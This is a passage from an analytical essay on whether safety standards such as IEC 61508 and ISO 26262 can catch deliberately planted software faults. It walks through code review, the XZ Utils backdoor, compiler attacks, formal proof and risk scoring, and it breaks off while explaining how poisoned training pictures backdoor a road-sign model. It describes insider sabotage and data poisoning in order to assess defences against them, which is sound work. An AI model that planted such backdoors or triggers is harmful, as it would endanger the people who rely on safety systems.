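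All of this is guidance, and NPSA warns readers not to quote the code as if it were a specification, so an assessor can't reject a product merely because its supplier ignored the code. Practice also seems to lag behind the research. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), British government guidance, reports that nobody had yet provided model tools or practices for integrating safety and human factors work with the government's "Secure by Design" approach. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for a joint safety and security argument because, it says, there was little guidance on how to structure one.

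### Which measures are enough, and who signs

A critic can accept the shared list of hazards but object that it identifies only what could go wrong. Suppose the list for the tank includes "valve stays open above 10 bar", with the wrong unit and the backdoor among its causes. IEC 61508 specifies the reviews and tests for SIL 3 that address errors like the wrong unit, so there is a recognised point at which the supplier has done enough. To guard against the backdoor, the supplier might require approval from a second person, a third, or outside reviewers, but the SIL doesn't indicate how many of these checks are enough.

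Lisova and colleagues face the same difficulty. They want engineers to classify all safety hazards on one scale, but also to record whether each came from a safety or a security perspective, because the origin helps them choose measures. Where the remedy comes from a security standard, somebody has to translate the strictness of one standard into the terms of the other. Analysts who left motive out when listing the hazards therefore have to consider it when choosing remedies. Guidance on evaluating risk where safety and security meet is still under development, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*.

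The shared hazard list also doesn't determine who signs the assurance statements. The rail code recommends aligning safety and security approvals and making accountability traceable to the board. The Department for Transport's *Guidance on Rail Rolling Stock Procurement Specifications* (2026), which covers the purchase of passenger trains in Great Britain, describes cyber security assurance as "separate from and additional to" safety assurance. It calls for a signed statement from a named person or organisation, setting out what the assurance covers, what the assessors examined and what they found. A train maker could work from a single list of hazards and still deliver separately signed statements for safety and cyber security. Both assessments could still leave out a developer who can release brake software alone, as in the hand-over between assessors.

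## Whether measures against mistakes also stop planted faults

A supplier achieves systematic capability mainly by following development measures designed to guard against mistakes. If those measures also catch sabotage, classifying a planted fault as systematic makes it the responsibility of people who can deal with it. If the measures miss sabotage, the supplier of the shutdown function can reach SC 3 and claim SIL 3 with little reason to believe that the code contains no backdoor.

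*Cyber-security meets functional safety*, an article from the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, argues that many means of achieving systematic safety integrity resemble those that defend a system against cyber attack. It concludes that a security assessment can count safety work the supplier has already done. However, its examples are Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton, all malware that attacked installed systems. Whether the claim extends to a hostile developer depends on the measure, because some measures rely much more than others on the developer's honesty.

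Part 3 of IEC 61508 and Part 6 of ISO 26262 contain the measures for software. The 2025 IEC draft of Part 3 has a binding annex on selecting techniques and a non-binding annex on the properties that software needs for systematic capability.

### Traceability

Traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to its design, code and tests. Engineers can trace forwards from the requirements to find any that somebody forgot to implement, and backwards from the code to find any that nobody asked for. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 "highly recommends" traceability at SIL 3, so a supplier who leaves it out has to justify the decision.

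For the tank, the important direction to trace is backwards, from code to requirements. An engineer who looks for the requirement behind each line will find none for the backdoor or the forgotten test command. The check works the same way whatever the developer intended, which is one of the best arguments for treating a planted fault as systematic.

Programmers often record the links between their own code and the requirements, because they know the code best. Suppose a 300-line function handles messages from the plant network, and the record links it to the requirement "the controller shall answer status requests". The saboteur's six lines are inside that function, so the record looks complete. Exposing them requires links to individual branches of the code, and someone other than the programmer must make or check those links.

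A bolder saboteur could add a requirement for a "remote service mode" and link the backdoor to it. The traceability check would then pass at any level of detail, and only someone who questioned the requirement would notice. Learned components are hard to check for a different reason: training determines their behaviour, so there are no lines of code to trace to requirements.

### Code review

A reviewer normally assumes that the author wants to hear about errors and has described the change truthfully. A hostile author can present a backdoor as a fix for a service tool, or spread it over several changes that each look harmless.

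Reviewers miss a lot even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers didn't necessarily do better. The reviewers were unfamiliar with the code, and a web application differs greatly from a shutdown function, so the result is a poor guide to detection rates in a SIL 3 project, but it does suggest that one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that code is free of faults.

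Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change must pass review. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. They selected the reviews by outcome, so the ratio isn't a detection rate. Some differences between the two groups would help a saboteur. For example, reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched many directories, and a saboteur can write a change that does.

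Telling reviewers what to look for seems to help. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, detected a flaw in input checking much more often when the attack it allowed was easy to see. Prompting them to look for the flaw also helped somewhat, although many still missed it. A supplier could therefore improve its reviews with little effort by asking reviewers how a colleague might have hidden a fault in the change.

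The tank's backdoor may be easier to find than the flaws in these experiments. Many web vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, which is hard to notice, whereas the backdoor is extra code containing an unusual number. But the saboteur could choose a less conspicuous fault, such as entering 145 in the field measured in bar. A reviewer would then be as likely to notice it as the honest mistake, and a developer who got caught could claim it was one. A routine pressure test would still expose that fault, so the saboteur has to choose between a fault that looks like a mistake and one that passes the test.

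### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor shows how an authorised developer can avoid review altogether. XZ Utils is a free compression package found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on it for more than two years and had become a maintainer, with the right to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers through SSH, the usual service for remote logins.

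The attacker hid the hostile code in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository. Someone who reviewed every change in the repository would have seen unreadable test files but no code that used them. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the attack used release and build machinery.

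Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the performance of a database. SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than normal. Freund traced the delay to liblzma, the package's compression library, and published the finding on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected release. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted an affected release.

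Configuration management, which both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require, is well suited to countering this attack. It means controlling exactly which files go into a release. If a second person at the supplier builds the shutdown software from the reviewed source and compares the result with the official release, an extra script shows up as a difference. In the XZ Utils case, the difference was easy to overlook because release packages routinely contain generated files that aren't in the repository.

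The discovery itself owed more to luck. Freund investigated an unexplained result, as a good safety engineer would, but he noticed it only because the hostile code was slow. Comparing a message with a 32-bit value takes a few billionths of a second, and nobody at the chemical plant would notice the delay.

### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They look for things that would be errors in almost any program, such as reading a variable before setting it or writing past the end of a list. The backdoor compares two numbers and sets a flag, which is valid code with no such errors.

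*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the wider problem that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. An engineer could similarly ask a model why a shutdown function reacts to one particular network message. The experiments used past bugs and a search for unknown ones in existing software, so we can't infer from them how well a model would do against a programmer who is trying to fool it.

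Data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program, is more promising. If the specification lets only the pressure sensor and a manual button affect the valve, any path from the network to the valve command is an error, and an engineer can find it without knowing the trigger. This works best for simple designs. If operators can legitimately change the pressure limit over the network, a path already exists and the backdoor can use it without being noticed.

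### Testing and code coverage

Testers who work from the specification would send the saboteur's value only by chance. They also measure which parts of the code ran during the tests, known as coverage. At SIL 3, IEC 61508 highly recommends tests that take every branch in the code, and ISO 26262 does the same for ASIL B and above. If all the tests pass and one branch has never run, somebody has to explain what that branch is for. ISO 26262 mentions "unintended functionality" among the things coverage analysis can reveal.

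Coverage can thus expose the backdoor without anyone guessing the trigger, but it again matters who explains the untested branch. The developer who planted it may call it a precaution against corrupted messages and write a test for it. The developer may also avoid adding a branch. If the software looks up each message in a table of 200 commands, the developer can add a 201st entry that changes the pressure limit. The same code runs for every entry, so coverage stays at 100%.

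Some real packages use other methods to get past testers. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes nine hostile components on NuGet, a site from which programmers download ready-made code. They appeared under a single alias in 2023 and 2024 and had 9,488 downloads. About 99% of the code did what it advertised, with roughly 20 malicious lines among thousands. Most of the packages attack database programs. After a date in 2027 or 2028, each query has about a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program.

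Sharp7Extend, the package aimed at industry, is disguised as an extension of Sharp7, a genuine library for communicating with Siemens controllers. It includes a complete copy of Sharp7. From installation until June 2028, it shuts down the program on about 1 in 5 operations. A second fault begins 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts and makes about 80% of commands to the controller fail while appearing to succeed.

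The delay would defeat a short acceptance test of the commands. It wouldn't defeat a tester who let the system run overnight and read each value back from the controller, since the chance of ten commands in a row getting through is only about 1 in 10 million. The shutdowns are even easier to observe, because they start immediately:

P(ten operations without a shutdown) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A tester who ran ten operations would thus see a crash about nine times in ten. The danger is that the tester will mistake the cause because, as Pandya points out, the crashes resemble network trouble or faulty hardware. A team that records them as random hardware failures will replace a circuit board, see the crashes continue, and perhaps replace another.

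The evidence is limited because Pandya works for Socket, which sells protection against such packages, and because a download doesn't mean that a plant installed the code. A supplier working to SIL 3 would be unlikely to build a shutdown function from an unvetted download, although someone might use one in the plant's ordinary control software. Still, Pandya's recommendations include verifying that each command took effect, a normal safety measure that would detect a loose cable as readily as sabotage.

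### Compilers and tool qualification

Every measure applied to source code depends on the compiler translating that code faithfully into machine instructions. IEC 61508 puts compilers in its most demanding class of development tools because their output ends up in the product. The 2025 IEC draft has a separate binding annex on confidence in such tools, which covers planning, classification and documentation. ISO 26262 requires an assessment of whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely later steps are to detect it. For some tools, it allows a good record in earlier use as evidence.

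Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can deceive anyone who reads source code. Thompson's method has three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a second password that always works.
2. Change the source again so that, whenever the compiler compiles itself, it adds both changes to the new copy.
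3. Build the compiler from this source, then delete both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now looks clean, but both are still compromised, and every new compiler built with the old one inherits the trap. A saboteur who did this to the supplier's compiler could put a backdoor into the shutdown function without changing its source, so traceability and code review would not find it.

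Tool qualification probably wouldn't find the fault either. A compiler that misbehaves only when it recognises two particular programs will pass a general test suite and build up an excellent record over years of use. That record is good evidence against ordinary compiler bugs, because they turn up when many people compile many different programs.

A better check is diverse double-compiling, which the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed and named. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the build is repeatable and the suspect compiler was really built from that source, the two files match. The second compiler can have faults of its own, provided it doesn't contain the same trap. Ordinary tool qualification doesn't require suppliers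 to do this check.

### Formal proof

Another way to guard against a compromised compiler is to prove properties of the machine instructions themselves. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says one advantage of working on compiled programs is that the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a model. For the tank, the property might be:

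For every reachable state and every input: pressure > 10 bar ⇒ the software commands the valve to close

The backdoor makes the statement false, because the software can now reach a state where it ignores the pressure. No valid proof of the statement exists, and anyone attempting one will get stuck at the saboteur's lines. They don't need to guess the trigger or suspect the developer, because a proof must cover all 4.3 billion values at once. It must also cover every date if the model treats the clock as an input that can take any value.

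Until recently, this was too expensive for most suppliers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, a small trusted program, verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

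OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a formal verification that took about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. A shutdown function could well be small enough to verify in the same way.

However, Anthropic's proofs show only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The sabotaged shutdown function could meet that standard, since the software runs normally while the valve stays open. Such a proof rules out both deliberate and accidental crashes, but not faults of either kind that fall outside the stated property.

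Over 70 days, Shlyakhtun and colleagues used AI agents to write proofs of memory safety for parts of the decoder in XZ's liblzma library. The proofs would not have stopped the 2024 XZ backdoor, because that attack didn't depend on a memory error and used the build process, which the proofs don't cover. The researchers also had to rewrite the control flow of the central function before their tools could handle it. A supplier who did the same would need to make sure the product contained the proved version.

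Models are also incomplete. Anthropic's model assumes a single-threaded program, and OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover abnormal hardware behaviour. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which proves a theorem about the compiled kernel of a small operating system, lists what must be taken on trust, including the proof checker and the processor model. It also states that the result is a precise theorem, not a general finding that the kernel is free of bugs. Thompson's problem is therefore reduced but not eliminated, since someone could in principle tamper with the checker.

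A saboteur's best target is then the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that writing these well has become the bottleneck because of AI. If a hostile engineer adds "unless service mode is active" to the property for the tank, the proof will succeed with the backdoor in place. Shlyakhtun and colleagues had humans approve every change to a model or specification, mainly to keep the agents from changing what they were supposed to prove. The same rule would help against a hostile employee, because a reviewer can read one sentence about pressure and a valve far more carefully than thousands of lines of code.

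### Diverse versions

Design diversity protects against a lone saboteur even if nobody finds the fault. If a developer on channel A's team adds the backdoor, channel A stops responding to the pressure after the trigger arrives, but channel B, which another team wrote, still closes the valve. The shutdown then fails on 1 in 100 demands instead of 1 in 10,000. That is only in the SIL 1 band, but if both channels ran the same software, the shutdown would fail on every demand.

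Diversity may work even better against a lone saboteur than against mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program in 1986. The versions failed together more often than chance would explain, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two developers are unlikely to plant the same backdoor with the same trigger unless they conspire.

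This protection is incomplete, though. Either channel can close the valve, so a saboteur on one team can still shut down the plant or close the valve on a technician. Both teams also work from one specification and may use the same compiler or downloaded library, so a saboteur who alters any of these can affect both channels.

### Independent assessment

The independence that the IEC draft of Part 1 requires mainly protects against people overlooking their own errors or giving in to a project manager who wants to ship. It also helps against a lone insider, because an outside assessor has no reason to cover for the developer. But assessors spend much of their time on records that the developer helped to write. An assessor who chooses some files, asks for an explanation of every branch and watches a colleague rebuild the product relies much less on what the developer says.

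### How far the measures carry over

The table compares the measures for four versions of the tank fault. In the first, the developer forgot to remove the test command. In the other three, someone sabotaged the code, a requirement and the compiler, respectively.

| Measure | Forgotten test command | Sabotaged code | Sabotaged requirement | Sabotaged compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Likely to find it | Finds it if someone else checks the links in detail | Misses it | Misses it |
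| Code review | Likely to find it | May find it | Misses it unless the reviewer questions the requirement | Misses it |
| Static analysis | May find it through data flow | May find it through data flow | Misses it | Misses it if it reads only source code |
| Tests with branch coverage | Likely to find it | Finds it if the trigger has its own branch and the explanation fails | Misses it | May find it if testers measure the compiled program |
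| Proof that the valve closes | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it if the property repeats the bad requirement | Finds it if the proof covers the compiled program |
| Diverse versions | Protect if only one team left it in | Protect if one team is honest | Do not protect | Protect if the teams use different compilers |

TÜV Rheinland's claim is reasonably well supported for sabotaged code. Every measure in the table offers some protection against it, and most become stronger if someone other than the author explains the code. The claim is much weaker for sabotaged requirements and compilers. Several of the security measures the article suggests, such as limiting physical access and ruling out remote terminals, are aimed at intruders and would do little to prevent either kind of sabotage.

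Nobody seems to have measured how often a full set of SIL 3 measures catches a developer who is trying to evade them. The closest evidence is from the review experiments, which tested single reviewers or single reviews, mostly on honest mistakes. Classifying a planted fault as systematic therefore brings some real safeguards against it, but how effective they are is unknown.

IEC 61508 also ranks its measures by how well they suit mistakes, and a supplier guarding against sabotage would rank them differently. Formal proof and diverse software depend least on any one programmer's honesty. At SIL 3, however, the 2010 edition only recommends formal proof and at most recommends diverse software, so a supplier can omit both and rely on traceability, reviews and tests that the developer helped to prepare.

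## How likely a planted fault is, and whether that can be estimated

People who want to leave planted faults to security standards often start from the fact that safety engineers work with failure rates and sabotage doesn't have one. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separating the safety and security meanings of a Chinese word, contains the usual version of this argument, in which safety risk combines the probability of harm with its severity and doesn't typically come from an adversary who pursues a goal and adapts. A sensor rated at 100 FIT fits that description, but nobody can give a comparable figure for a developer who might write a backdoor.

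### Mistakes have no failure rate either

If sabotage fell outside functional safety because nobody can give it a rate, so would accidental errors, such as the programmer entering 145 in a field measured in bar. IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures either.

A SIL comes with a probability, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that software meets it. Software takes on the SIL of the safety function it serves, along with a reliability requirement, but the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring evidence that the software is that reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which somebody had adequately demonstrated the figure to assessors. The supplier of the tank's shutdown function claims SIL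 3 for its software because it followed the recommended methods, and nobody has estimated how often its programmers make mistakes.

ISO 26262 also does not use the probability of a fault to set the ASIL, which depends only on severity, exposure and controllability. Brakes that fail to respond to the pedal get the same ASIL whether the supplier's programmers are careful, careless or dishonest, as long as the effect on the car is the same.

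### What the scales measure

The standards use four scales, and only the SIL is a probability.

| Scale | Standard | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | IEC 61508 | How rarely a safety function must fail dangerously | 1 to 4, each with a band of probabilities |
| ASIL | ISO 26262 | How strictly engineers must develop a vehicle function | A to D |
| Attack feasibility | ISO/SAE 21434 | How easily someone could carry out an attack | Very low to high |
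| Security level | IEC 62443 | How strong an attacker the system should withstand | 0 to 4, in seven areas |

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines attack feasibility as the "ease of successfully carrying out" the steps of an attack. It expresses risk in terms of feasibility and impact, without mentioning probability. Analysts can choose among three methods for rating feasibility, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs's *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). The most detailed adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires, so a higher total means a harder attack.

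With the point values that Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce, an analyst at the brake supplier might score two ways of getting the same backdoor into the software like this:

| | Outsider who breaks into the supplier | Developer at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Internal to the supplier: 7 | Internal to the supplier: 7 |
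| Access | Up to a month: 4 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The outsider's attack is in the hardest of five classes, which starts at 25 points. The developer's attack scores 11, which puts it in the second easiest class, or in the easiest if the analyst gives no points for knowledge the developer already has. The result is sensible, but it describes only what a developer could do, so every colleague with the same access and skills also scores 11, including those who would never sabotage anything.

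The other two methods suit planted faults less well. One gives a higher rating the further away the attacker can be, so a developer working directly on the code might get the lowest. The other uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that multiplies four numbers, one of which falls from 0.85 to 0.27 as the attack requires more privileges. The need for release rights could cut the developer's score by about two-thirds, even though the developer already has them. Two analysts could both follow the standard and rate the same backdoor very differently.

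Security levels in IEC 62443 describe the attacker but don't indicate how often such attackers appear. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) lists the levels. Level 1 covers casual or unintended violations. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and little motivation. At level 3, attackers have sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems. At level 4, they also have extended resources and high motivation.

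### Why a SIL cannot be converted into a security level

SIL 3 and security level 3 are not equivalent, even though both scales go up to 4. An engineer who knows that a shutdown function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands still doesn't know how skilled an intruder it would withstand. A well-defended controller can also have an unreliable sensor. The shared vocabulary is misleading too. The book chapter *Integrity* notes that "integrity" is a probability in IEC 61508 but a quality of a system in IEC 62443.

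The scales also differ in form. A safety function has one SIL, whereas a zone of a plant can have a different security level in each of seven areas, such as access control and data confidentiality. That makes 78,125 combinations. Braband finds "no simple match" between the scales and sees an overlap only at security level 1, because the operator errors and foreseeable misuse it addresses are also safety hazards. Braband therefore proposes that every safety-related signalling system meet the level 1 requirements. Safety standards already cover more than half of these 41 requirements directly.

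A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 tried to calculate the security level from risk, much as safety engineers calculate a SIL. The analyst rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get the risk R. The required level was then:

Security level = whole-number part of (R/4 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 4

For the tank's backdoor, the impact is critical, which scores 5. The result then depends entirely on what the analyst believes about the developer:

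| Likelihood | R | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Remote (1) | 5 | 1 |
| Unlikely (2) | 10 | 2 |
| Possible (3) | 15 | 3 |
| Likely (4) | 20 | 4 |
| Certain (5) | 25 | 4 |

An analyst who trusts the supplier's staff would call sabotage remote and specify protection against casual or unintended violations, although sabotage is neither.

The draft failed its vote. Braband's main theoretical objection is that the ratings only put likelihoods and impacts in order, so multiplying them has no meaning. Suppose a "likely" computer worm would have a "minor" impact, scoring 4 × 2 = 8, while the backdoor scores 1 × 5 = 5. If the committee had numbered the impacts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the same order, the worm would still score 8 but the backdoor would score 16. Which risk ranks as more serious therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

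### What railway security can share with safety

Braband, who works at Siemens, wants to keep safety and security as separate as possible but accepts that they can share a process. Engineers can treat threats as one kind of hazard and include the security requirements that affect safety in the safety case. A railway's safety authority would then see safety and security in one argument.

Braband doesn't extend this to probabilities. Past data don't predict future attacks well, because one newly discovered vulnerability can change the threat immediately, and targeted attacks don't happen at random. A safety authority also has to accept the assessment, and subjective probabilities are hard to handle in an approval process. Citing earlier work with Schäbe, Braband advises against calculating security risks at all.

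Braband then observes that both the causes of an attack and the flaws it exploits are systematic. This weakens the argument for separation, because the reason for rejecting probabilities applies to design mistakes as well as attacks. However, Braband is writing about attacks on railway systems in general and doesn't discuss whether a planted fault meets IEC's definition of a systematic failure.

Braband describes a German railway standard that rates a realistic attacker instead of estimating a likelihood. Analysts score the attacker's resources and know-how, then use the scores to look up a preliminary security level. They lower the level by one if the attacker needs access to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack has little effect on safety. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) uses the same method in a worked example and reports that a German rail research project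 used it too.

The method doesn't suit insiders well. A developer of signalling software has few resources but knows the system, which gives a preliminary level of 3. Because the supplier's change log would identify the author, the final level drops to 2, which is meant for attackers with generic skills and little motivation. But the log may not deter a developer who can claim to have forgotten to remove a test command.

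Some researchers still assign probabilities to railway attacks. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025) sets the chance that malware spreads within one part of a train control system at 0.001, and the chance for a network attack at 0.0001. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) derives its figures for a hypothetical attack from published vulnerability scores and leaves comparison with expert judgement to future work. These numbers can help an engineer compare two designs, but they are assumptions and can't support a claim about how often attacks will happen. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) instead grades risks from low to very high, which is closer to Braband's advice.

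### A trigger that testing will almost certainly miss

If the trigger arrives at random, the chance that a known backdoor acts is easier to calculate than the chance that somebody plants one. *Example of a Safety-Critical Element With Deliberately Unreliable Function* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a real case similar to the tank's. Ladkin's colleague Rainer Faller had come across critical software with an undocumented maintenance mode that disabled various safety functions and that only one specific 32-bit number could switch on. Ladkin asked whether such software could pass an assessment based on statistics alone.

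Suppose that each demand on the tank's shutdown function comes with one independent, random 32-bit value, and that the software resets after every demand. The chance of the trigger appearing is then:

P(trigger) = 1/2³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per demand

This is about 43,000 times smaller than 1 in 100,000, the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for a single system under the IEC draft. The backdoor would therefore not visibly change the SIL.

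Ladkin finds that the software, in continuous use, meets the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That holds if the software receives one value an hour, but at one value a second the trigger would arrive about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is only in the SIL 2 band. Ladkin doesn't conclude that such software is acceptable. He wants IEC 61508 to make suppliers include any such mode in the design specification so that assessors can consider it.

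Testing doesn't help much either. If the shutdown really failed on 1 in 1,000 demands, the chance of 4,600 independent tests all passing would be:

(1 − 1/1,000)⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

After 4,600 passes, engineers can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support the same figure. Supporting the tank's limit of 1 in 5,000 would take about 23,000 tests.

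The chance that any of the 4,600 tests contains the trigger is tiny:

4,600 × 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

That is about one in a million. The testers would almost certainly see no failures, and their claim would be correct as long as the values stayed random. But someone who knows the number and can reach the plant network can make the shutdown fail at will by sending the number before the next demand. Ladkin notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) that a malicious insider with this knowledge could cause almost continual loss of the function.

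### When operation no longer resembles the tests

IEC 61508 allows the statistical claim only if the distribution of the test data is identical to that of the demands in operation. Ladkin insists that "identical" be taken literally, because a single additional input can disable the software.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much a mismatch between tested and real demands matters. In one example, 3,000 tests cover five kinds of demand and support a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Only six of those tests cover the rarest kind. If that kind rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of real demands, the failure probability that the same tests support worsens to about 1 in 25. Another 300 tests of the rare kind would improve it to about 1 in 450.

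For the backdoor, the relevant kind of demand is one that follows the trigger, and the testers have tried none of those. The tests can't rule out that the shutdown fails every time. If t is the share of demands that follow the trigger, the highest failure probability consistent with 4,600 passes at 99% confidence is approximately:

t + (1 − t)/1,000

With random values, t is negligible and the limit stays at 1 in 1,000. If someone sends the trigger before one demand in ten, the limit becomes about 1 in 10, and if they send it before every demand, it becomes 1. One test of a demand preceded by the trigger would expose the fault, but testers who don't know about the trigger have no reason to run that test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a related difficulty with AI systems, whose existing test cases often don't follow the distribution found in operation.

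A date trigger is worse, because no past test can include a future date unless somebody sets the clock forward. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that fails on 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. They argue that statistical models of software are flawed and miss hidden functions whose triggers were chosen by a malicious person.

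Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the leap-year example misuses statistics. The date is an input, so years of operation on earlier dates justify no confidence about later ones. Ladkin sees no problem in principle with hidden modes if their triggers arrive at random, because the usual models already include the resulting failures, but concedes that modelling becomes difficult otherwise. The two sides disagree about whether engineers should use these statistics at all, but neither offers a way to estimate how often a saboteur's trigger will arrive.

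### How likelihood changes when the software does not

Ladkin's chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* divides the exploitation of a vulnerability into five levels. The forgotten test command in the shutdown software could pass through all of them:

| Level | What people know or have done | What the chance of harm depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody remembers the command | The value arriving by accident |
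| 2 | A technician suspects a hidden mode but doesn't know what it does | The value arriving by accident |
| 3 | The technician learns that a stored setting disables the pressure check, but not how to change it | The value arriving by accident, until someone works out how to change the setting |
| 4 | Someone finds the value in old notes | Whether anyone wants to use it and can reach the system |
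| 5 | Someone has loaded a program into the controller that can issue the command | Whether anyone starts that program |

At the first three levels, Ladkin accepts that a vulnerability causes accidental harm at some frequency. At the last two, he considers "probability" the wrong word, because nobody can use engineering to estimate the chance that someone has just argued with a lover and wants to do damage. A deliberate backdoor effectively starts at level 5, because the developer has already put the means of attack into the product.

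Ladkin would replace probability with a measure of what is possible. This measure combines the level with the severity of the hazard, and includes whether the attack comes from inside or outside the system and whether it runs automatically. A backdoor triggered by a date would rank as a greater threat than one triggered by a person sending a value, because nobody needs access to the plant to trigger it.

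This works better for known vulnerabilities than for planted faults that may not exist. An assessor can't assign a level to an undiscovered backdoor. Assuming level 5 for every product would be cautious, but it wouldn't distinguish a supplier whose releases need two approvals from one where a developer can release code alone.

### Accidental and deliberate triggers

Thomas's point that the probability of a catastrophic failure may depend mostly on how much someone wants to cause it is easier to apply if that probability has two parts:

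P(failure on demand) = P(fault is present) × P(fault acts, if present)

Engineers generally can't estimate the first part for either mistakes or sabotage. They can often measure the second part for mistakes by running realistic tests. For the backdoor, the second part could suddenly rise from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, without any change to the software, if someone decides to send the value.

Likelihood therefore distinguishes most planted faults from most accidental ones, but there are exceptions in both directions. If a saboteur's code leaves the valve open at random on 1 in 50 occasions, it behaves statistically like an ordinary bug, and about 230 tests have a 99% chance of exposing it. The forgotten test command is accidental, but once an attacker learns the value, its failure probability is as unpredictable as the backdoor's. The estimate depends on whether someone can choose when the fault acts,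 not on who inserted it or why.

This difference doesn't remove planted faults from the systematic category, because IEC's definition sets no condition on how often a failure occurs, but it does limit what test results can prove. If the supplier supports its SIL 3 claim with 4,600 successful tests, the safety case should state that the tests support the claim only if nobody is sending inputs to make the shutdown fail.

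## When the fault is planted through training data

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no lines of code like the ones somebody typed into the shutdown function to keep the valve open. Suppose a car slows or stops based on a model that reads road signs from a camera. Someone who wants the car to ignore certain stop signs can add pictures to the model's training data without touching the software.

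### How poisoned pictures create a backdoor

A sign-reading model computes its answer from a picture's pixels and millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program shows the model a picture, compares its answer with a label that a person has attached, such as "stop" or "80 km/h", and changes the parameters slightly to move the answer towards the label. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures.

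Suppose the collection has 500,000 pictures and an attacker adds 250 more. Each shows a stop sign with a small yellow square stuck in one corner, and each has the label "80 km/h". Security researchers call this poisoning. Training tries to reduce the total error:

total error = error on the 500,000 clean pictures + error on the 250 poisoned pictures

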